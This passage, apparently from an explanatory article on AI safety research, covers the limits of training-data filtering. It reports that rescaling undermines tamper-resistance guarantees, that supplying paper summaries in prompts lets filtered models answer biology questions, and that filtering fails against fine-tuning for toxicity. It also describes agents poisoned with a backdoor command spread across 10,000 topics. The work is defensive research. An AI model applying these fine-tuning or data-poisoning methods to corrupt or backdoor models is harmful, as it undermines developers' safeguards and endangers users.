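Their mathematical argument is stronger. Rescaling can change how fast a model learns without changing its function, so any measure of how much the model knows stays the same. A guarantee based on that measure alone therefore can't exceed the resistance of the fastest-learning rescaled version. They also construct a simple model that learns the right answers in a single step, even though its internal representation contains no information about them. A certificate for tamper resistance would have to bound how fast the model can learn as well as what it knows.

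Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models each question with the summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models answered well because they could understand the summaries without having learned the biology in training. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together. The practical danger may be limited, because someone who has the right document can read it without a model's help. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this weakness by supplying sensitive documents only to users it trusts.

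Another limit is that filtering may do little to protect behaviour that does not depend on specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another team, which had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A backdoor also needs hardly any specialised knowledge. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned had to learn a single command from documents on 10,000 different topics, and a filter that removes one dangerous subject would have let nearly all of those documents through.
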